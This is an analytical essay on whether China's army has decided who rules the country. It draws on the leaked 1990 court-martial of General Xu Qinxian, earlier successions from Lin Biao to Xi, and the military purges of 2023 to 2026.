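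In May 1989, some people in the army asked why Deng could move troops alone when the Central Military Commission (CMC) had, as they put it, three chairmen. Yang told an emergency CMC meeting on May 24 that anyone who asked this did not understand the army, because the vice chairmen only assisted and advised the chairman. Xi's chairman responsibility system has since turned much the same idea into detailed rules.

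Torigian gives more weight to Deng's prestige. The officers knew Deng as a revolutionary leader with a military record, and Zhao had nothing comparable. The older generation also believed that the party needed one man to make the final decisions, so rejecting Deng would have meant rejecting the party. Wan Li, who chaired the legislature and was considered a liberal, said he would follow Deng whether Deng was right or wrong.

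Zhao seems to have partly accepted this. At Deng's home he opposed martial law but said it was better to have a decision than not to have one. He refused to carry out the decision, tried to resign, was talked out of resigning, and then stayed away from the meeting that announced martial law. His absence infuriated Yang because the empty seat showed everyone that the leadership had split. Zhao did not tell any commander to disobey, so the army never had to choose between two sets of orders.

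### The order reaches the 38th Group Army

Until recently, historians knew little about how Deng's order reached the troops. In November 2025 someone leaked a six-hour video of the secret court-martial of Major General Xu Qinxian, who had commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from Beijing. Three historians of the crackdown consider the video authentic, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to March 17, 1990, based on the video. The fullest transcript is China Digital Times' *1989年徐勤先违抗戒严命令案庭审实录* (2025), which is in Chinese. Editors made it from poor audio with help from AI models, so small errors are likely.

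On the morning of May 18, Yang Shangkun gave the order to Zhou Yibing and Liu Zhenhua, the commander and political commissar of the Beijing Military Region, one of seven regional commands at the time. They had brought no staff, and Yang gave them no written order. Their region had to supply about 50,000 troops. The 38th Group Army was to send 15,000, the 27th, 63rd and 65th Group Armies 10,000 each, and the Beijing Garrison the rest.

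The region then called in the units separately. Wu Renhua, one of the historians who vouch for the video, suspects it did this to keep the generals from sharing their doubts. Xu was in a Beijing hospital, where he had passed a kidney stone the day before. His commissar, Wang Fuyi, offered to go in his place, but the region insisted on the commander.

Xu reached the meeting room at about four in the afternoon. Liu explained why the leaders had chosen martial law, and a deputy commander, Li Laizhu, told Xu to bring 15,000 men with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armored vehicles. They were to be in place in western Beijing on May 20.

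Xu took four pages of notes, which the court read aloud. They suggest that the leaders were nervous about their own soldiers and not quite sure of their legal authority. Units were to leave behind new recruits and anyone who might cause trouble, and officers were not to tell the men how long the operation would last. The troops were to try not to open fire or kill anyone. Legal scholars were still working out whether the premier's power to declare martial law covered the capital.

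### What Xu admitted and what he denied

Xu first asked what "other weapons" meant and questioned whether his tank division had 200 working armored vehicles. Then he said that he disagreed.

He admitted most of what followed. He had told the generals that this was a political event involving the masses and needed a mainly political solution. If the leaders had to use force, the police, the People's Armed Police and the garrison would be enough, and the field army could wait outside the city as a threat. He had suggested that the Politburo, the State Council and the CMC meet to discuss it properly. He had added that the legislature could discuss it too, since the constitution now placed the army within the state system. His main worry was that good and bad people were mixed in the crowds and his soldiers would not know whom to hit. He said a commander who did this well might be a hero, and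 one who did it badly might go down as a sinner in history.

He also admitted asking the region to send the order to his army without him. When the generals said this would look bad, he replied that his superiors could appoint him and could also dismiss him.

The prosecutors made the more serious allegation that Xu had said such an order should come from the state and that issuing it in the party's name was inappropriate. That would have been an attack on the party's right to command the army. Xu answered that he had never said or thought this. He also denied telling the generals to find someone else. He said he had suggested a written order only because his notes might contain mistakes that nobody could check later, and that he had accepted the reply that written orders often follow spoken ones.

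There are reasons to doubt both the evidence for the more serious charge and Xu's own account. Three of the generals in the room reported the remark about the party's name, and one said he had worked partly from notes. But they made their statements about two months later, after meetings at which, Xu complained, they had discussed his case. Two of the statements share several sentences almost word for word, which suggests that the witnesses had conferred or used a common draft. Xu was facing prison, so he had a strong reason to play down what he had said.

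Torigian guesses that Xu mentioned the legislature but never denied that the party commanded the army, and this seems the most likely reading. Many people who wanted a peaceful outcome had hoped that an emergency session of the legislature would bring one, so by 1990 the prosecutors had a political reason to make any mention of the legislature sound like rebellion.

There is much less doubt that Xu refused to lead. When the judge pressed him, he agreed that a commander who would not take part was personally refusing to execute the order. Wang Fuyi had also made a written record of Xu's call that evening, but its last line is covered in ink. Wang testified that the line had recorded Xu's refusal to carry out the order or to command, and that he had blotted it out because he feared it would leak and hurt morale.

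The trial also undermines a popular story that Xu refused because the order lacked Zhao's signature. The region's head of operations testified that there was no written order, so there was nothing for Zhao or Xu to sign. Torigian thinks Xu hardly knew where Zhao stood. China Digital Times repeats the story in the preface to its own transcript, and Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) says he refused to sign a deployment order.

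### A refusal that left the army free to march

Xu did nothing to hold back the 38th. After the generals criticized him and told him several times to pass on the order, he telephoned Wang at around five o'clock, gave him the full instructions and said he did not want to take part. At about seven he called Liu to say that he had passed on the order and that nobody should come to him about it again. Then he went back to the hospital.

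His colleagues in the 38th were furious, but they wanted him back. The next day they sent a deputy commissar, Wu Yunzhong, to his bedside, and Xu gave in and promised to join the command post in Beijing. He also offered advice, including keeping ammunition from individual soldiers. In the full Chinese text of his trial, Wu testifies that Xu agreed to go, although in Human Rights in China's abridged English transcript, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Wu testifies that Xu still refused.

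He was too late, because Yang Shangkun had decided the night before to remove him from command, and the region had already told the 38th to cut off contact with him. Wu was on the road that morning and had not heard. Torigian finds Yang's decision understandable but not inevitable. Keeping Xu in place would have helped to hide the split, but he had wavered once and might do so again at a worse moment, and other commanders might copy him.

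Xu formally lost his post on May 23. No law covered disobedience to a martial-law order, so the prosecutors relied on a rule that let courts punish an act by analogy with the most similar crime, in this case disobeying orders in combat. Xu called the analogy forced, because in a battle it is clear who the enemy is. The court sentenced him to five years in prison. After his release he received the benefits of a deputy army commander and lived mostly in Shijiazhuang, where the military watched him closely. In a 2011 telephone conversation he said he had no regrets. He died in 2021.

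Xu objected to sending armed soldiers into Beijing. He had already sent unarmed men in three times that spring, on April 22, April 27 and May 4, to help the police keep order. Crowds had blocked their trucks, shopkeepers had refused to sell them food and some people had spat at them, but nobody had been badly hurt. He told the court that if those same crowds met soldiers with guns, bloodshed was bound to follow.

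The Cultural Revolution probably also mattered. The army had taken over much of civilian government during it, and many officers later lost their careers for backing the wrong side. The 38th had joined in the factional fighting in the Hebei city of Baoding in 1967. Yang Baibing, who headed the army's General Political Department and was Yang Shangkun's half-brother, acknowledged on May 31, 1989, that some officers feared repeating those mistakes.

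Xu thought a party rule supported him. Under a 1980 rule, members who disagreed with a decision could state their view but had to carry the decision out, except in an emergency where doing so would immediately cause serious consequences. Xu invoked that exception, and events proved him right about the consequences. But the rule does not specify who judges whether the exception applies, and in practice the leaders do.

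### What held up the army, and how it got through

The 38th set out without its commander. One of its deputy commanders testified that Xu's absence had not affected the preparations at all and that the forward headquarters had reached Beijing three hours early. This testimony weakens the prosecutors' argument that Xu had disrupted the operation.

The people of Beijing and Baoding stopped the 38th. More than 1,500 students lay down in front of one division as it left Baoding. On the evening of May 19, crowds surrounded the lead column in western Beijing and held it for over nine hours, until most of the troops turned into nearby military compounds as the crowd cheered. Some party members called the operation a military coup because the troops had moved before Li Peng issued the martial-law decree the next morning. On the evening of May 20, Zhou Yibing had to report to the CMC that the 38th's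 15,000 men were not in position.

Xu's refusal may have made the crowds bolder. An American news agency reported it at 11 p.m. on May 18, about seven hours after the meeting. From May 20, other armies got telegrams claiming that the whole 38th had refused to suppress the protests. The military region had to send its chief of staff and a deputy commissar to steady the 38th. But rumors about the 38th had started before Xu refused, and the army's newspaper had published a denial on May 17. People who were ready to lie down in front of trucks probably did not need Xu's example.

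Older and more famous soldiers also objected. Seven retired generals wrote a letter calling for a peaceful solution, and so did two retired marshals, Xu Xiangqian and Nie Rongzhen. John Culver of the Brookings Institution writes in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026) that serving senior commanders opposed the intervention at first too. The letter writers had great prestige, which had mattered most in 1976, but Deng had at least as much. They appealed to the leadership and did not ask any unit to stay in its barracks. Torigian knows of no formal punishment for any of them.

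Deng and the rest of the leadership responded by bringing in units from other military regions, giving the 38th a new commander, and trying again two weeks later with far more soldiers. The orders on the night of June 3 were again spoken, and they included vague phrases such as "at all costs". The 38th became notorious that night for firing on bystanders as well as people who resisted, and into an apartment block where senior officials and the widows of party elders lived. Torigian wonders whether the 38th would have killed fewer people under Xu.

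The broadest refusal came after most of the killing. On the morning of June 4, crowds stopped about a hundred vehicles of the 28th Group Army at Muxidi, in western Beijing. The soldiers did not believe what residents told them about the night before, so young people fetched bloodstained clothes from a nearby hospital. Some soldiers then tore off their insignia and threw their rifles into the moat. At about half past twelve, a helicopter sent by Liu Huaqing, the commander of the martial-law forces, arrived and broadcast an order to hit back if anyone blocked the way. The 28th stayed in place for some hours, then withdrew.

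This account comes from Wu Renhua, whom Torigian quotes. The authorities investigated the 28th for almost half a year and then moved its commander and commissar to lesser provincial jobs. Their punishment was much milder than Xu's, although a whole formation had publicly ignored a direct order. But other units had taken the square by then, so the refusal put nothing at risk.

Xi later told officers that in 1989 the enemy had not managed to draw away a single soldier. That is true in the narrow sense that no unit changed sides, but it leaves out a good deal.

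### Who would take the blame

At the meeting on May 18, Xu had asked who would be responsible if something went wrong. The generals said they would all share responsibility. Xu replied that in practice it would fall on whoever had been directly in charge.

Deng said that if martial law turned out to be a great mistake, he would be the first to take responsibility, and history could charge it to his account. Torigian sees this as a major difference from Moscow in August 1991, when Soviet hardliners sent troops into the city but failed to use them against Boris Yeltsin. There is no evidence that the troops would have refused to storm Yeltsin's headquarters. The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, called off the attack because he suspected that the other plotters wanted the army to carry it out and then take the blame.

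The comparison suggests that soldiers are more likely to shoot when one leader is clearly responsible for the decision. A contested succession would lack such a leader. But the comparison does not fully explain 1989, since Xu refused the order even though Liu told him at the meeting that Deng had approved it.

### Jiang's rise and the fight inside the army

Deng and a few other elders had settled on Jiang Zemin by the end of May, before the troops took the square. The Central Committee made Jiang general secretary on June 24 and removed Zhao from all his posts. Deng resigned as CMC chairman in November and handed that job to Jiang too. Jiang had no significant military career, and there is no sign that any general proposed him or had the chance to reject him.

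Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest. He later said that Deng had twice sent word, in 1990 and 1991, that he hoped Zhao would return to work. Zhao would not say that the crackdown had been right. If the story is true, Deng still decided whether Zhao had a future, and the army had no say.

The generals did have a great deal to fight over among themselves. Culver describes one camp led by Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, who tried to purge or sideline important generals who had at first opposed the intervention. Deng's camp, which resisted them, included elders and senior officers who had also opposed sending in the army. Between June 1989 and mid-1992 the leadership replaced six of the seven military region commanders, cut the CMC from ten members to four and changed the army's entire representation on the Central Committee. The contest ended when both Yang brothers lost all their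 military positions just before the party congress of October 1992. Only Xi's recent purges have gone further than the upheaval of those years.

Torigian, by contrast, sees no large purge after 1989. He suggests that too many people had sympathized with the students, and that punishing them all would have revealed how many there were and created pressure to rehabilitate them later. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Torigian is describing punishment for what people did in the crisis and Culver is describing who held the top jobs over the next three years. A general can also lose a command because a rival wants it or because he is due to retire. Culver gives totals but does not discuss the six commanders individually, so his figures do not show how many of them lost their posts because of 1989.

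The Yangs lost out even though they had carried out Deng's order, while the senior officers who prevailed after 1992 belonged largely, in Culver's judgment, to the groups that had opposed the intervention. Liu Huaqing, who had sent the helicopter to Muxidi, was one exception, and he joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 1992. An officer's standing with Deng in 1992 mattered more to his career than his record in June 1989.

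Jiang gained the most, although he had commanded no troops in the crisis. He was a civilian chairman with no following in the army, and the fall of the Yangs removed the two men best placed to overshadow him.

### What refusal achieved

Xu's refusal embarrassed the leadership a good deal and worried it for a few days about one unit, but it did not keep the 38th out of Beijing. His replacement led it in on June 3. The plan never depended on one commander, because four other formations had similar orders and Wang could pass on instructions as well as Xu could.

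Refusal might have worked if several commanders had tried it together. Yang Shangkun feared this, and he may have been right to. But the generals got their orders separately and by word of mouth, and had two days or less to act on them. Organizing a joint refusal would have been a conspiracy, and Xu, who insisted throughout that the 38th should obey, did not want that. Deng did not need any particular person to obey, but he still needed thousands of people to pass on the order and carry it out. AI might reduce that dependence.

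In 1989 the army was a reluctant instrument of Deng, who could hardly have survived politically without it. He said himself that if martial law proved a great mistake, he would fall without anyone having to push him, and a general mutiny would quickly have proved it one. The army had something close to a veto because it could bring Deng down by failing to carry out his orders, but the officers who might have used that power mostly wrote letters or went along. The army was not an arbiter either, because Zhao never gave it a rival order to obey. Deng and the elders, rather than the army, chose Jiang.

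## How often has the army decided who rules China?

Two or three times since 1971, the army has probably held a veto over who ruled China. It has never had to arbitrate between rival leaders, because no two leaders have given it conflicting orders. In most changes of leader, it did nothing that outsiders could see. The usual examples, 1976 and 1989, suggest a more active role because they are the ones that involved armed men.

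RAND's *The Military & Political Succession in China* (1992), written by Michael Swaine for the US Air Force, gives the army a much larger role. It calls the army the "ultimate foundation for and arbiter of power" among party factions, and points out that every major leadership crisis since 1949 had involved military leaders or armed units. The second point is correct but doesn't prove much, because for decades most of China's top leaders were former revolutionary commanders, so almost any fight among them would involve some soldiers. It is more useful to ask whether the result would have been different if the army had wanted something else.

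### Lin Biao, 1971

Lin Biao should have been very hard to remove. He was a marshal, the defense minister and one of the best Communist generals of the civil war. Mao chose him as heir in 1966, and the party constitution named him as the successor. His associates ran the general staff and the air force. In ChinaTalk's *Lin Biao*, the historian Yu Ruxin, who interviewed more than fifty retired officials and officers, argues that people still underestimate the army's role in the Cultural Revolution.

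Mao and Lin fell out after a party meeting at Lushan in August 1970. A year later Mao toured southern China and talked to senior political and military leaders there about Lin's future. Lin's family, then at the seaside resort of Beidaihe, heard about these conversations in early September.

According to the official account, Lin ordered a coup on September 8. His son Lin Liguo, an air force officer, had drafted the plan, called "Project 571" because the number sounds like the Chinese for "armed uprising". The plotters meant to kill Mao by sabotaging his train, but Mao changed his route and returned to Beijing on September 12. Early the next morning Lin, his wife Ye Qun and their son took off in an air force jet, which crashed in Mongolia, killing all nine people on board.

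Soviet experts later examined the bodies and confirmed that Lin was among the dead. The plot is much more doubtful. Teiwes and Sun, in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao*, accept that Lin fled but conclude that he "most likely (although not certainly)" knew nothing of any plan for a coup or an assassination. If there was a plan, it was probably his son's. A party historian in the military told them that the authorities had compiled the 571 outline from confessions by Lin Liguo's associates, and that its name came from a scrap of paper with the number circled on it. Wu Faxian, the air force commander and a key witness against Lin, reportedly regretted his testimony and claimed to have made up parts of it to please his interrogators.

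It is also unclear whether Lin meant to leave. His daughter warned the guards that her mother and brother were taking him away against his wishes. But his chief bodyguard, who jumped out of the car on the way to the airport, claimed that Lin had asked how long the flight to Irkutsk, in Siberia, would take. Teiwes and Sun rely a good deal on interviews with unnamed historians. Records that might have settled the matter are gone, because in the late 1970s the Politburo approved the destruction of telephone logs, minutes and diaries from those days.

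Whichever version is right, the army did almost nothing for Lin. When the premier, Zhou Enlai, learned about the jet, he told Wu Faxian to ground it. Wu was one of the generals closest to Lin, but he telephoned the airport and ordered the pilot not to fly. The pilot promised to stay on the ground and then took off. Zhou suspended Wu and three other top generals the next day. Within a month the leadership had purged more than a thousand senior officers, and no unit defended them.

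Lin's family had considered flying to Guangzhou, in the south, and setting up a rival party headquarters. That would have forced regional commanders to choose between the two headquarters, and no one since 1971 has come closer to making the army decide who rules. By the official account, the family dropped the idea as impractical once they heard that Zhou was investigating.

Mao decided the result, and the officers who mattered obeyed him. Teiwes and Sun find little sign that Lin or his top generals wanted military rule. They think Lin never opposed Mao politically and had tried to follow Mao's wishes, as far as he could make them out.

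### Hua Guofeng, the chairman who lost

Unlike Lin, Hua chaired the CMC, and he also led the party and the government. He resigned as premier in September 1980. By mid-1981 he had lost the other two posts, and Deng took over the CMC.

Hua helped bring this about. In July 1977 he agreed to Deng's return to office, and he brought back thousands of other veterans who had been purged in the Cultural Revolution. At a party conference in late 1978 these veterans attacked Hua's allies. Hua did nothing to protect one of them, Wang Dongxing, whose guards had arrested the Gang of Four. Hua's investment plan also ran into financial trouble, which let Chen Yun take over economic policy. Once the party began to criticize the Cultural Revolution openly, Hua's rapid promotion during those years counted against him. In late 1980 he offered to give up his remaining posts, and the Politburo accepted.

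No troops moved in any of this, but the army still mattered. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Joseph Torigian calls Deng's control of the military a critical part of the contest. Deng had directed the joint operation of two field armies in the Huaihai campaign, one of the decisive battles of the civil war, while Hua had joined the party much later and had no such record. Deng also had little regard for procedure, and met dozens of people to arrange Hua's removal while Hua was abroad.

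People close to Hua thought he could have put up a bigger fight, and some powerful figures urged him to. He refused because he had watched infighting damage the party for decades and did not want more of it. It is hard to know whether fighting would have worked. The party's rules and habits favor whoever is already in charge, and Torigian says in the Democracy Paradox interview only that Deng might have won anyway. But Hua had few real ties to the officers he formally commanded, so an order to move against Deng would probably have failed. The army therefore probably held a veto here, though again nobody tested it.

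RAND credits much of the army's influence in these years to Marshal Ye Jianying. But Ye, the country's most senior soldier, did not get the leader he wanted either. He supported Hua until very late and then accepted the outcome.

Swaine's list of crises also includes the fall of the party leader Hu Yaobang in January 1987, which most accounts of the army's political role skip. Party elders complained that Hu's Secretariat was acting without consulting them, and Deng had lost confidence in Hu. Deng then chaired the Central Military Commission, so Hu had no obvious way to appeal to the army even if he had wanted to.

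### Three quiet successions

Deng's death in February 1997 left no power vacuum, though many people had expected a crisis. The National Interest's *Unsettled Succession* explains that Deng held no formal post by then and had made sure that others filled all the top ones. Jiang Zemin had been CMC chairman for more than seven years.

Jiang's own departure was less orderly. ChinaFile's *China's New Rulers*, written just before the party congress of November 2002, predicted that Hu Jintao would become general secretary there and CMC chairman the following March. Hu did become general secretary, but Jiang kept the CMC chairmanship until September 2004. For almost two years the army took its orders from a man who no longer led the party. If Jiang and Hu had fallen out badly, the generals might have had to choose between them. They did not have to, and outsiders know very little about what the generals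 told either man in private.

The arrangement limited Hu's power for years. In *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, describes how two generals promoted at the end of Jiang's tenure, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, became the vice chairmen under Hu and helped Jiang keep influence in retirement. Hu twice asked the CMC's discipline inspectors to investigate Gu Junshan, a corrupt logistics general whom Xu protected, but the investigation went nowhere. Hu reportedly had to bring in the party's civilian inspectors, and even then Gu wasn't removed until May 2012. The army never threatened Hu's job, but it could ignore him on matters it cared about.

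Perhaps the generals had little reason to want more than that. Wuthnow notes that Jiang and Hu both left the army's autonomy alone. When Jiang made the army give up most of its businesses, he compensated it with double-digit budget increases. An essay in War on the Rocks gives the leaders after Deng more credit, arguing that they kept the army out of their power struggles and governed well enough to give it no cause to step in. Both explanations may be true, but an army that is getting the money and autonomy it wants will look professional even if it isn't.

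In November 2012 Hu handed over leadership of the party and the CMC at the same time. Nobody outside the leadership knows exactly why he did not copy Jiang. One possible reason is that he would have had no network of grateful generals to work through in retirement. In Mattingly's data, career ties to Hu had not helped officers win promotion while he was in power. Xi, by contrast, started out with ties to four of the ten generals on the CMC, while Li Keqiang, who became premier, had ties to one.

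### Bo Xilai and the rumors of a coup

The one open scandal of that succession had come earlier in the year. Bo Xilai, a Politburo member and the party secretary of Chongqing, wanted a seat on the Politburo Standing Committee. In February 2012 his former police chief fled to the US consulate in Chengdu, and in March the party dismissed Bo. Rumors of a coup then spread on the Chinese internet, with talk of gunfire and military vehicles in central Beijing.

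They remain rumors, since no good evidence of a troop movement has come out. The court that sentenced Bo to life in prison in 2013 convicted him of bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power, not of plotting with soldiers. He did have friends in the army, and Mattingly writes that Xi's later corruption investigations helped remove officers whose association with Bo made their loyalty suspect. But having those friends did not mean he had troops to call on, and he did not resist when the party leadership decided his fate.

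### The cases side by side

| Case | What the army did | What decided the result | Army's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971: Lin Biao falls | Commanders obeyed Mao and Zhou; no unit moved for Lin | Mao's decision to drop Lin | Instrument, at most |
| 1976: arrest of the Gang of Four | The regular army mostly stayed still while the Central Guard made the arrests | A plot by Hua, Ye and Wang Dongxing | Veto-holder, untested |
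| 1978–81: Hua loses to Deng | Nothing openly, but officers had far more respect for Deng | Deng's standing, and Hua's refusal to fight | Veto-holder, untested |
| 1987: Hu Yaobang falls | Some military leaders were involved in the politics | Deng and the elders | None clearly shown |
| 1989: Zhao Ziyang falls | Enforced martial law, with delays and some refusals | Deng and the elders | Instrument, with something close to a veto |
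| 1997: Deng dies | Nothing visible | Jiang already held the top posts | None |
| 2002–04: Jiang gives way to Hu Jintao | Served under Jiang until he left the CMC | Probably a bargain among party leaders | None visible |
| 2012: Bo Xilai falls | No confirmed troop movements | The party leadership | None |
| 2012: Hu gives way to Xi | Nothing visible | Hu's departure from both posts | None visible |

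The later entries in this table are vaguer because almost nothing from inside the army has come out about 2004 or 2012, while memoirs and trial records exist for the older cases. If a general made a quiet threat in either of those years, the table would still say "nothing visible".

### Office, prestige and unity

Holding the CMC chairmanship may have been less of an advantage than it first appears. The chairman got his way in 1971, 1987 and 1989, and Bo fell while Hu Jintao was chairman. But Mao and Deng were also the most respected men in the system, and would have been without the title. Only Hua's case really separates the effect of the office from that of personal prestige, and he lost despite being chairman. The chairmanship probably counts for more today, because no living politician has a revolutionary record to set against it.

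Military prestige explains Deng's victory over Hua and Ye's usefulness in 1976, but it does not explain Lin's failure, since his record as a commander was as good as almost anyone's. Leaders succeeded when they had such high standing in both the party and the army that people could believe the regime depended on them. That belief also kept reluctant officials behind Deng in 1989. Jiang, Hu and Xi all came to power without that kind of standing.

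Unity among the civilian leaders is the explanation that best fits the cases in the table. The army stayed out when they agreed on a successor, or at least hid their disagreements, and it mattered most when they split. This explanation is somewhat circular, though. 1981 looks fairly orderly because Hua gave up, and one reason he could not have won was that the army preferred Deng. If losers give up because they expect the generals to oppose them, the leadership will look united and the army irrelevant, even though the army's preferences decided the outcome.

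Nine cases are too few to separate three explanations that overlap this much, and the cases are not independent, since Deng is central to four of them. The fact that the army has never been the arbiter also rules out very little. Even if the cases were independent and the army had a 28 percent chance of becoming the arbiter in each succession, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no such case in nine.

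The losing side never asked the army to choose a side in any of these cases, so nobody knows what it would do if asked. Lin's family gave up on Guangzhou, Hua would not fight, and neither the Gang of Four nor Zhao sent the troops a rival order.

### Swaine's factions and Mattingly's promotions

If two people claimed power, personal networks inside the army might matter a great deal, since officers who doubted both claimants could turn to people they trusted. Swaine and Mattingly tried to map such networks, thirty years apart, and reached very different conclusions about how dangerous the networks were.

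In his RAND study, Swaine traced the careers of nearly 200 senior party and military leaders. He focused on the field armies, the huge formations that fought the civil war and whose corps had become group armies by 1992. He assumed that men who had fought together for years would trust one another in a crisis. On that basis he identified five factions, each led by one or more elders, plus two "wild cards", the old generals Wang Zhen and Li Desheng. Deng's comrades from the Second Field Army were the strongest group in the military. Yang Shangkun's faction was weaker nationally but had support among the armed units around Beijing.

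Swaine concluded that some form of military involvement was likely after Deng. He expected an alliance of party and military leaders to make a quick, limited move in the capital, with Yang Baibing as its probable backer or target. Because the civilian heirs had weak ties to the army, he thought they might seek support from generals. He did not expect a mutiny, because he judged that most combat units were "politically passive" and would move only on orders from above.

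The Yang brothers fell in October 1992, just after Swaine had finished his main text, and he added a postscript lowering his estimate of the chance of intervention. When Deng died four years later, the army did not intervene. This doesn't cleanly refute Swaine's forecast, because the man at its center had already gone, but Jiang managed without the kind of armed backing that Swaine thought a weak successor might seek. Swaine could infer from officers' shared service who might help whom, but not whether anyone would want to act.

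Mattingly had far more data, covering 1,295 senior officers and over 12,000 postings since 1949. He counted two officers as connected if they had served in the same unit before the senior one joined the CMC, and then checked whether the connection helped the junior one get promoted. Under Hu Jintao, officers tied to Guo Boxiong were more than 25 percentage points more likely than their peers to become full generals, and those tied to Xu Caihou were more than 50 points more likely. Those tied to Xu were also about 50 points less likely to have combat experience. Many officers had evidently paid for their promotions. According to one report, Xu kept over a ton of cash at home, much of it in boxes labeled with the payers' names.

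Under Xi, the advantage disappeared. Ties to his long-serving vice chairmen, Xu Qiliang and Zhang Youxia, had no statistically detectable effect on promotion to full general, while ties to Xi helped. Mattingly concludes that the army has become much less likely to support a split in the leadership.

Mattingly's promotion data are better evidence than Swaine's factions that patronage inside the army changed, but they show whom the system rewards while the top leader is in charge, not whom an officer would follow if that leader were gone. Officers bribed Xu Caihou for jobs, but it is hard to imagine them risking their lives for him in a coup. By Mattingly's measure, the army had strong factions under Hu, yet the 2012 handover went smoothly, so factions do not always lead to intervention, though they may make it easier.

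Wuthnow also objects to counting shared service as a bond with Xi, because he thinks most of Xi's ties to officers are probably superficial. Most of those ties come from having worked in the same province at the same time, whereas Deng had fought a war alongside his Second Field Army comrades. Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work, came from a group army reputed to be a stronghold of Xi loyalists, but he came under investigation in November 2024.

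A network of generals who do owe their careers to Xi makes a coup against him very dangerous to attempt, but their ties to him give them no particular reason to agree on who should replace him. Mattingly's forecast that elite politics will stay as it is likewise applies only while Xi is healthy and does not retire.

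## What have the purges of 2023 to 2026 done to the army's political weight?

Most of the army's top generals have lost their posts or vanished from public view since 2023, including most of those Xi himself had promoted. By November 2026, only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin remained on the seven-seat CMC. The army therefore has very little ability to resist Xi while he is healthy. Its political weight after Xi is harder to judge, because the generals who are gone could have either blocked an heir or vouched for one.

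### From the Rocket Force to the high command

In his first term, Xi purged Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, the CMC's two vice chairmen under Hu Jintao, and two sitting CMC members. The present wave began in 2023, when he removed the defense minister, Li Shangfu, and rumors spread that Li's predecessor, Wei Fenghe, was also in trouble. The early cases centered on the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. Investigators looked into corrupt procurement going back to the force's creation in 2015, and Xi eventually purged all four of its past commanders.

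The campaign then reached the men who ran the army as a whole. Miao Hua, the head of political work, came under investigation in November 2024. He Weidong, a vice chairman of the CMC whom Xi had picked and promoted quickly, made his last public appearance in March 2025. By October 2025 the party had expelled both. When the Central Committee met that month, 22 of its 33 generals were absent, according to OSW, a research center in Warsaw. The party had expelled eight of them and had not explained the absence of the other 14. By custom, alternates fill empty seats in order of ranking, but the committee passed over every army officer on the list.

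The Standard's *Chinese Communist Party elite body replaces 11 members at key meeting* reported that Zhang Shengmin, then 67, was promoted at that meeting to replace He Weidong as second-ranked vice chairman. The first-ranked vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, was purged three months later.

### The fall of Zhang Youxia

On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, were under investigation. Zhang was a member of the Politburo and the most senior officer with combat experience, from the 1979 border war with Vietnam. His personal ties to Xi had also made him seem safe. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) recounts that their fathers came from the same part of Shaanxi province and fought together in the revolution. The sons grew up in the same elite circles in Beijing.

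The formal steps against the two men took nine months. On August 28 the legislature's standing committee removed them from the state CMC. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) noted that the party had not publicly removed them from the party CMC. As far as outsiders could tell, a general under investigation had formally remained a vice chairman of the army's highest command for seven months. On September 21 the Politburo expelled both men from the party, after the CMC had already expelled them from the armed forces.

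Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe received suspended death sentences in May. *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes two generals* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) places the sentences within a crackdown on scores of officials. In June, six generals lost their seats in the legislature (Phoebe Zhang, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*, 2026).

The Central Committee met again from October 26 to 29 and confirmed 33 expulsions, 16 of them of military officers. Only 162 of the 205 full members elected in 2022 attended. Hu Zimo (2026), in *The Fifth Plenum*, cites the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who found that this was the lowest turnout since 1968 among meetings with published figures. The committee also put Zhang Shengmin on the Politburo, the first time since 1994 that such a meeting had enlarged that body. The army had no one on the Politburo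 after Zhang Youxia's fall, and now has one seat instead of the customary two.

Xi has started to rebuild below the CMC. On July 3 he promoted two officers to full general and made one of them, Zhang Shuguang, head of the army's discipline body, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports the most recent appointments to come to light, those of new theater commanders. The evidence was the insignia officers wore and where they sat at a meeting in Beijing, which suggests how little outsiders know about the present high command.

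Nobody has joined the CMC. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), an Associated Press report from the last day of the October meeting, names Zhang Shengmin as the CMC's only member besides Xi. Prokerala's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), a news agency's digest of an article in The Diplomat, counts three filled posts besides Xi's, but this conflicts with the other reports and is probably a mistake. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar of the Chinese military, does not expect Xi to fill the five empty seats until the party congress in late 2027.

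### What "trampling" on the system means

After the January announcement, the army's newspaper said that Zhang and Liu had "seriously trampled on and undermined" the chairman responsibility system, which gives Xi the final decision on all major military matters. A vice chairman could violate that system by moving troops without permission, which would be close to a coup, but also by filling posts with his own people or keeping bad news from Xi. The newspaper did not say which of these Zhang had done.

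Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, writes in the CSIS essays on the purges that the charge is a convoluted way of accusing Zhang of not respecting Xi's civilian leadership. He suggests that Xi either saw Zhang as a direct political threat or took the army's slow progress toward Xi's goals as disloyalty. Christensen thinks these explanations overlap so much that arguing over them may be pointless. He dismisses corruption as the real reason because, he says, everyone near the top of the army had paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them.

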